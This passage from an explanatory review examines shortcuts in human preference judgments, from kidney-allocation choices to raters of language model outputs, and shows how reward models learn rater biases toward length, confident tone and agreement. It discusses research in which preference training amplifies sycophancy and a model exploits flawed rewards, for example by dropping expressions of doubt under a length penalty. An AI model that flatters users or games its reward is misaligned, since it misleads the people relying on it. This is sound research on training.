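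An important limitation of the comparison is that Morris and colleagues could not directly observe how people decided, so they judged the reports against models fitted to choices. Those models did not include thresholds or features that change each other's importance. The two homes also differed on every feature each time, so a lexicographic chooser never looked past the feature they ranked first. The fitted model would give all the other features a weight of zero, even if the person cared about them and would have used them to break ties.

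People's reports of how they make moral choices may be less accurate than their reports of how they choose homes. Someone who gave less weight to patients with criminal records might not want to admit it. Morris and colleagues raise this concern about choices that involve other people, but their experiments did not test it.

### A shortcut or a value?

Even a perfect account of how someone decides would not show whether they want decisions made that way. One of the people who cared only whether a patient had dependents explained that losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two, and that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". This person had considered the number of children and was reluctant to weigh one family's grief against another's. Someone else might use the same rule because it is quicker than thinking about each additional child. A hospital that gave weight to each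 additional child would be correcting this person's shortcut but overruling the first person's moral view.

The same is true of tie-breakers. Some interviewees thought it unfair to let non-medical facts decide who gets a kidney, and suggested using them only when the patients were otherwise equal. They ranked these facts last on principle. An analyst who instead gave each one a small weight would let several of them together outweigh a medical fact, which is what these interviewees wanted to prevent.

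Walasek and Brown's doubts about a common scale give a general reason to take rules seriously as values. They argue that people compare options by "covering values", such as how good a candidate is at teaching. Features that serve the same covering value can be traded off against each other. A candidate's conscientiousness can make up for shyness if both affect teaching, but it can't make up for weak research.

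This suggests that people use both weights and rules when allocating kidneys. Years of life gained and the risk of rejection both concern how much good a transplant would do, so people could weigh one against the other. Time on the waiting list may concern fairness, and past crimes may concern what a patient deserves. If medical benefit, fairness and desert have no common scale, a person has to decide which comes first. Walasek and Brown add that covering values can depend on a person's current goals or state, so a thoughtful person might put fairness first one day and medical benefit first another.

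The two-stage model does not allow for this. Its first three axioms together imply that the person chooses as if every patient had a single score, although none of the axioms mentions a common scale. If Walasek and Brown are right, we should expect some careful people to violate those three axioms. Cousins and colleagues accept that real choices sometimes violate them. They describe the axioms as how people would ideally like to decide, and ask whether an AI system should follow that ideal or people's actual decisions.

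On the opposite view, people do have weights, and they use rules to avoid the work of applying those weights. Morris and colleagues model people this way, treating each shortcut as a simplified form of full weighing. Some of the interviews support this view. Many participants said that weighing described them best. One who valued time on the waiting list would still put a new patient with a year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less, which is hard to explain if waiting time always came first. But people may say they weigh things because it sounds thorough, and the participants could not give exact weights, as Walasek and Brown would expect.

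If a rule only saves effort, people should use it less when the task is easier, as Killi and colleagues suggested for travel surveys. If it expresses a value, they should keep using it, and should defend it after seeing a case where weighing the factors would lead to a different choice. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues suggest leaving one number blank and asking the participant to fill it in so that the two patients have equal claims. Someone with a real exchange rate between years of life and years of waiting should give similar answers each time, while someone without one might refuse or give answers that vary widely. The question could also push people to invent a rate on the spot, so a single answer would be weak evidence of a real one.

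An analyst could also show people the rules that a model has learned about them. P4, for example, could look at the step in the learned rule between no dependents and one, and say whether a hospital should treat a parent of one and a parent of two alike. Cousins and colleagues leave such studies to future work.

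## The shortcuts raters use when they judge language model outputs

Kidney allocation studies describe each patient by a handful of features, so an analyst who suspects a shortcut knows which features to test. Raters who compare language model outputs read free text, often hundreds of words, with no list of features. They may judge a response by its length or by how confident it sounds, but the data contain only their scores or choices.

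### Two responses and a minute or two

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to score pairs of responses from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important". The prompts asked for product descriptions, how-to advice or summaries of news articles. Workers earned £0.30 per pair, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 85 seconds. Workers comparing summaries also had to read the news article in that time.

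Expert raters also hurry. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to compare pairs of legal documents written by a language model. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison but took a median of 1.92 minutes. That is enough time to read about 450 words at an ordinary speed, but in half of the pairs the documents differed in length by at least 595 words. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in three pairings, so they didn't have to reread everything each time, but many must have skimmed.

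The criteria for judging outputs are often vague, so raters often disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that search the web. When three experts judged 100 of these comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

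Raters often have to answer even when they have no view. The lawyers, for example, could not declare a tie. A rater in this position can satisfice, or settle for an answer that seems good enough, as some survey respondents do.

### Confident answers and missed errors

To find out what overall scores capture, Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of workers mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered a response's score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. A second experiment suggests that raters rarely notice factual errors, rather than that they care little about them.

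This time, the models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. Workers marked errors in the responses and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors then checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many responses each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Marked by workers | Marked by the authors |
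|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers found factual errors in about a fifth as many responses as the authors did when the responses were written with no instruction about style, and in less than a tenth as many when the style was assertive. Workers also marked more errors in cautious responses than in assertive ones, but the authors found the opposite. The authors suggest that cautious responses had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

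The sample had only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a couple of responses. The researchers also accept that their own marking was not strictly unbiased. But neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between their marking and the workers'.

Judging truth by tone is a natural shortcut for someone with no time to check, since people who sound sure often know more. This shortcut fails here because the hidden instruction set the tone. The workers' pay suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses.

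The workers were paying attention to the task, though. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses to a different prompt, workers rated those responses lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked them more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the prompt. The workers seem to have formed an overall impression that influenced their answers about the details.

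### Longer answers

Yang and colleagues had a model write each legal document at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, but it was almost always the longer one too. To separate quality from length, the researchers had the model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the better one. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs, whose originals they had judged earlier. The share of choices that went to the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

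If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 13 of the 20 percentage points by which the better document originally beat chance. Some of this preference for length may be reasonable, because a longer document can contain more useful analysis. The new versions may also have differed in other ways.

In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document 64% of the time when the two differed by no more than 337 words, and 66% when they differed by at least 962. Someone who values extra analysis should usually care more about a thousand extra words than a hundred, so the similar rates look more like tallying, which ignores how large a difference is. However, very long documents may have put some lawyers off.

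Not every group of raters favours longer answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between answers to scientific questions. Longer answers had no detectable advantage when other features were held fixed.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. If raters had always chosen the longer response, the gap would be much larger, unless the paired responses were nearly equal in length. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until responses became repetitive. So a developer can't assume a standard correction for length and has to measure how length affects ratings in each dataset.

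### Citations, agreement and stated confidence

The researchers whose choices Hou and colleagues analysed did not use the number of citations as a shortcut, although an answer full of references looks well researched. An increase of one standard deviation in the relative number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while the same increase in their variety raised it by 1.8.

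Agreement with the user may matter more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Experiments on users, rather than raters, suggest that people may not notice this influence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot confirmed their guesses, their confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points, but they were less likely to find the rule. The chatbot's default behaviour raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was not a statistically significant difference.

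A model's stated confidence can also make people more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions, saw a model's answer and then answered again. Their accuracy rose to about 70% whether or not the model stated its confidence. Their own confidence rose to 84.5% when the model stated its confidence and to 77.7% when it did not.

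### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference at all, not even for longer responses. They draw on Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

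A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of response. A measurement artifact arises when the rating process fails, for example because a rater misunderstands the task. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the process behind artifacts.

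People sometimes give quite different scores to two very similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%), on a scale that ran to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected harm scores for prompts from people in the United States, also on a scale that ran to 100, and 240 of 673 similar pairs (35.7%) differed by that much.

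Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
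| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

### How far the figures go

The 44 cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how common each type is. The 19.9% figure is not a reliable estimate of this either, because the prompts or responses were not identical in 71 of the 136 pairs, and a different response may deserve a different score. In an appendix, the same cutoffs give 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the analyst includes.

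The authors classified the cases by their own judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could see no plausible basis for a preference, so they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in this group, along with seven of the eight factual questions. They treat the close match between content and type as support for their scheme, but they had used the content to assign the types. Only four cases concerned contested values, the judgments that worry them most, and none of those four was classed as a non-attitude. The greeting's score may also have a simpler explanation, that the rater was comparing the greeting with whatever they had just read.

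The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent pairs of scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because each made the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores for those two prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. Random clicking would not favour one wording over the other, so many raters were probably reacting to the same words, unless they saw a real difference between the requests.

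### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict on a prompt. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this variance by the variance expected in random groups of the same person's scores, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

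The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, with a majority deciding whether each prompt was harmful. They report that dropping the less consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports 17 flips when panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Without a comparison with randomly chosen halves, it is hard to tell how many flips were due to consistency.

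The ratio is also a questionable measure of consistency, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives the mild prompts 20 and the serious ones 90 can look less consistent than someone who gives them all 95.

Part of the link with strictness may be mechanical, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's overall variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose a rater scores five prompts in each of three serious themes at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five prompts in a mild theme at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter rater gives every prompt 40 points more, up to the limit of 100, so all the serious prompts get 100. The stricter rater's average ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance is about 0.17, and the other rater's is 0.27, although both apply their standards equally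 consistently. With three mild themes and one serious one, the stricter rater would have the higher ratio, so the size and direction of this effect depend on the mix of prompts.

### The inattention objection

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the swings, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which random lapses would not explain. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the study's consistency ratio, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

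This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the greeting. A response to "Hello" is about as clear-cut as an item can be, and people may pay less attention to small talk than to a controversial question, so inattention could vary with content too. Attention checks catch people who click at random but may miss people who skim. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always spotted a response to the wrong prompt but missed most factual errors.

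### A shortcut applied every time

Consistency checks can't detect a rater who uses the same shortcut every time. Someone who always picks the longer response will repeat their choices even if the researcher changes the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee validity, and give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

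Dropping inconsistent raters can make the data worse. Suppose 30 of 100 raters always choose the longer response, while the other 70 read carefully but waver on close calls. Dropping the less consistent half removes 50 careful readers and raises the share of raters who choose by length from 30% to 60%.

Agreement between raters can be misleading, because people who share a shortcut will agree with each other even when they are wrong. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that workers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They describe this as good, but it doesn't establish that the workers were right.

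Researchers can expose a shortcut only if they think to test for it and then change the feature it relies on, as Yang and colleagues did when they made the worse document longer.

### Raters under strain

Raters may also judge differently when they are stressed or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for this. It defines a rater's state as their current emotions, attention and self-regulation, and suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

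Averaging would not remove such a shift if it usually went in the same direction. If strained raters make a fifth of the comparisons and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting response, raters overall will choose it 3 percentage points more often, however many comparisons the developer collects.

These numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare model outputs. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require companies' private records of individual raters.

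The pilot study they plan would test whether software can reliably measure emotional support in a language model's responses. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness, to three versions of an open model called Tulu 3 8B, taken from successive stages of its training. The study would not test whether strain affects raters either. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, so even a clear change between versions would be weak evidence about strain among human raters.

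Tiredness may also be one reason many people in the repeated kidney surveys came to rely on fewer features. A direct test would have raters judge the same list of comparisons over a long shift, with some working through it in reverse order. If length or warmth counted for more late in the shift in both orders, the raters' state would be a likely cause.

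## How reward models absorb raters' shortcuts, and attempts to correct them

If raters choose by length or tone when they cannot judge quality, a reward model fitted to their choices will reward length or tone, even if the raters care about neither.

### A rater who falls back on length

Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is better and one is longer by a fixed amount, which we call one unit. The better answer is also the longer one in half of the pairs. The rater can tell which answer is better in 60% of pairs and means to choose it. In the other 40% they can't tell, so they mean to choose the longer answer. Whichever answer they mean to choose, they click on the other one by mistake 5% of the time.

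When the better answer is also the longer one, the rater means to pick it either way, so it wins 95% of the time. When it is the shorter one, the rater means to pick it only 60% of the time. It wins 95% of those pairs, and it also wins by accident in 5% of the rest:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the lead in reward. Let q be the weight on quality and l the weight on one unit of length. The better answer leads by q + l when it is longer and by q − l when it is shorter, so

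q + l = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

q − l = ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36

Half the sum of these figures gives q = 1.65, and half the difference gives l = 1.29. These weights reproduce both winning rates exactly, so nothing in the fit looks wrong. But a rater who noticed quality in every pair, and slipped just as often, would have produced q = 2.94 and l = 0.

The error appears when answers differ in length by more than one unit. If reward grows in proportion to length, about 1.3 extra units outweigh better quality. A worse answer that is three units longer gains 3.87 points for length and loses 1.65 for quality, so the model predicts that the rater will choose it 90% of the time. A rater who keeps to the same rule would choose it 41% of the time, however much longer it was.

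Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.11, and with 100,000 it is about 0.01, but the estimates still centre on 1.29. New raters don't help either if they use the same shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work under shared conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

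Combining several reward models has the same weakness. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites research in which such ensembles reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared systematic errors.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

When developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, they usually add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation for the reward.

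In the worked example, longer answers won 68% of comparisons. Suppose the language model starts with equal shares of long and short answers, which differ in length by one unit, and equal shares of better and worse answers. Training with λ = 1 raises the share of long answers from 50% to 78% and the share of better answers from 50% to 84%. With λ = 0.5, they reach 93% and 96%. Once nearly every answer is good, the easiest way to gain more reward is to write even longer answers.

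A much smaller bias can grow in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shortcut that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 points to its lead. If λ is 0.1, the favored response ends up 3.3 times as likely as one that began equally likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how preference training can make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They assumed unlimited labels, so their results don't depend on a shortage of data. With weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices, whether they do depends on the raters' average log odds of choosing agreement over correction.

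This average can differ from a simple majority. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log odds are slightly below zero, so weak optimisation would make agreement rarer. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards could make agreement more common instead. If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has few such answers to amplify.

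The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had the reward model pick the best of several responses, picking from a larger number led to more agreement on those questions and more correction on the rest.

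### When a value and a surface feature go together

Length and quality varied independently in the worked example, so the fit could at least give each its own weight. But if two features always go together, the choices don't show which one mattered. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family doctors.

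The benchmark measures whether language models infer a user's values or surface preferences from the user's choices. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In each choice, for example, one option might combine avoiding harm with formal language and the other justice with informal language, and the user always picks the first. The test question then swaps the language styles, and the model must predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm with informal language or justice with formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

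The nine models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, five versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. On average, they followed the value rather than the surface feature in only 30% of predictions, and none reached 50%. Forty examples worked no better than five, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, while explicitly telling them to go by the value raised the average only to 33%.

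The examples fit both explanations equally well, and some real users do care about formal language, so the low score does not mean that the models were usually wrong. The result after explicit instructions is more informative, because the models then knew which kind of explanation to look for. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices. People in a similar check also knew the user's value in advance, so there is no figure for how often a person would infer it unaided.

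Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the models examples in a prompt and did not train any reward models. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned to reward length instead of quality could still use the same design to separate the two.

### Discounting choices that look biased

If some choices are more trustworthy than others, a developer can give them more influence. Horter and colleagues ask an AI judge to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

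β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where the logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

The judge assesses the rater's answer as well as the question. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method would discount that choice but give full weight to the correct answer.

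The researchers used two sets of questions designed to trigger such biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one, and in the main experiments they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained reward models on these labels and used the reward models to fine-tune language models.

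| Share of correct answers | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | about 9–10% |
| Fine-tuned with β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly, so the method improved accuracy even though most of the labels were wrong. The 8.3-point gain over the original model on BRU was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

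The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the labels instead of collecting them from human raters, with a fixed share of correct labels for every question. They also helped the judge by tuning k and θ on questions whose correct answers they knew and, on CogBias, by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its verdicts where it was usually wrong. The method achieved almost nothing where the judge could barely recognise a bias, with gains of at most one point on the four kinds of bias where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

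### What a discount can and cannot recover

The correct labels in the minority were essential. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. When the two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the reward towards the answer it favours in proportion to its β. The correct answer therefore scores higher only if the β on its label is more than three times the β on each biased label. With five biased labels, it would have to be more than five times as large.

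If all the raters choose the biased answer, no positive β can reverse the result. A low β weakens the push towards that answer, and a β of zero removes it but leaves the developer with no information about the pair. The developer can conclude that the raters really preferred the other answer only by making a further assumption about how the bias affected their choice.

Discounting can also go too far. Suppose a judge in the length example knows which answer is better and discounts every choice of a longer, worse answer. If each of those labels counts for about a thirteenth of an ordinary one, the length weight falls to zero. If each counts for a fiftieth, the length weight becomes −0.67 and the reward model penalises long answers, because the judge has discounted the mistakes that favour length but left accidental clicks on short answers at full weight.

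If a judge can already tell which answer is better, the rater's choice adds little. The questions in BRU and CogBias have correct answers to aim for. In ordinary conversations, the judge has to decide whether liking a long or comforting reply is a bias or a reasonable taste, and that decision rests on a normative assumption that can't be inferred from the choices. One person in the kidney interviews gave parents of one child and parents of two the same priority. This was a considered view, but a judge checking for insensitivity to numbers might treat it as an error.

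Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good defence for the Linda puzzle, but it would not cover most of what raters judge.

### Other corrections applied to the same rater

Developers can correct preference data in several other ways. The table shows how some of them would affect the weights in the length example.

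| Correction | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Extra length that outweighs quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 1.29 | 1.3 units |
| Collect more labels from the same rater | 1.65 | 1.29 | 1.3 units |
| Discard comparisons until longer answers win half | 1.65 | 0.54 | 3.1 units |
| Keep only pairs the rater answers the same way twice | 3.31 | 2.58 | 1.3 units |
| Assume the rater's β is 0.5 instead of 1 | 3.31 | 2.58 | 1.3 units |

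Balancing the data by length helps but leaves some of the bias, because quality also affects which answers win. In this simple example, the developer could do better by fitting both weights and then setting the length weight to zero. Real reward models have no separate measure of quality, though, and longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more.

Removing the reward for length can also push a model towards another shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when the model was trained without the penalty. A likely reason for the rise in confidence is that expressions of doubt add length, so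 a model penalized for length drops them.

Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have counted the correction as a success. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also proved that a developer can't tell whether a correction has done this from scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if the developer knows how good each response really is. The developer has to examine what the language model writes after training and measure other biases as well as the targeted one.

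Some corrections overshoot, as the judge did in the length example. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the best current models penalised them.

### Asking raters for reasons

When two features always occur together, a rater's stated reason can show which one mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up large boxes. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so a reward model may learn to prefer red. If the rater adds that they chose a movement "because it picks up the large box", the method trains the reward model to base the preference on features related to that reason. When the researchers swapped the colours, reward models trained this way were up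 to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained by other methods.

Raters can also choose their reasons from a fixed list. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of robot routes with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". When they added the learned reward to a simulated robot's task reward, the robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The lower figure is for a robot trained on the task reward alone, so the result doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

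People can also correct the reasons that a model attributes to them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed participants plain-language statements of what a model had inferred from each of their choices, and let them reject or edit the statements. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these edits could improve predictions of the participants' other choices, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

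The better predictions may only mean that the model has learned people's shortcuts more accurately. Reasons also help only if people know why they chose as they did. A rater who picked an answer for its length may sincerely say that it was more thorough. None of these three projects tested whether raters of language model outputs can report such shortcuts.

### Repeated comparisons and models of individual raters

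Having raters repeat comparisons shows how often they would make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. These ten chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences for their reward model. With so few comparisons, the difference between the two percentages is uncertain.

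Selecting for consistency removes guesses, but it can strengthen a shortcut. If the rater in the length example judges each pair twice, noticing or missing the quality difference independently each time, keeping only the pairs with matching answers squares each response's odds of winning. This doubles the reward model's weights on quality and length, so its predictions become more confident but it still trades quality for length at the same rate. Ghafouri and colleagues, who recommend such checks, say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves reward models.

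Other researchers model each rater separately. *PEBS* (2026) addresses differences in how raters use a scale from 0 to 100. A single model for everyone fits an average rater who may not exist, so the method adjusts for how each rater uses the scale. It also pulls each rater's estimates towards the group's, so that a few scores don't change them too much. This can correct for a rater who never scores above 70, but not for a preference for longer responses that all raters share.

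Another common choice is to use a separate β for each rater. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this describes a rater with one number that stays the same in every context. Our rater is reliable only when they notice quality, and changing β rescales their quality and length weights without altering the balance between them. A model with separate quality and length weights for each rater could show who relies on length most, but the developer would still have to decide whose weights to trust.

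### Whether the errors average out

Ghafouri and colleagues set out several reasons many developers might think current methods work well enough. Inconsistent ratings may be minor deviations that cancel out over many judgments, and existing statistical models can allow for differences between raters and questions. Even if the problems are real, they may be too rare to affect the finished language model.

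The rater's accidental clicks make the reward model's weights smaller but do not favour either answer in the long run. Quality also gets more weight than length in the example, so for answers one unit apart, the model always scores the better one higher. A developer who tested it on pairs like these would find no errors. Better data can help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified comparisons, collected under clear instructions, substantially improved reward models on every benchmark the researchers used.

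Errors from a shortcut that raters share don't cancel out, and a reward model that scores perfectly on pairs one unit apart in length can still misjudge answers that are three units longer. Optimisation makes these longer answers more common, so whether the error matters depends on what the trained model writes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much the inconsistencies they found affect finished models. They suggest that developers could start cheaply by repeating a small share of comparisons.

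Developers may also depend less on raters as more training uses rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this possible, but note that human preferences remain central to safety training and personalisation, where a computer often can't check the answer.
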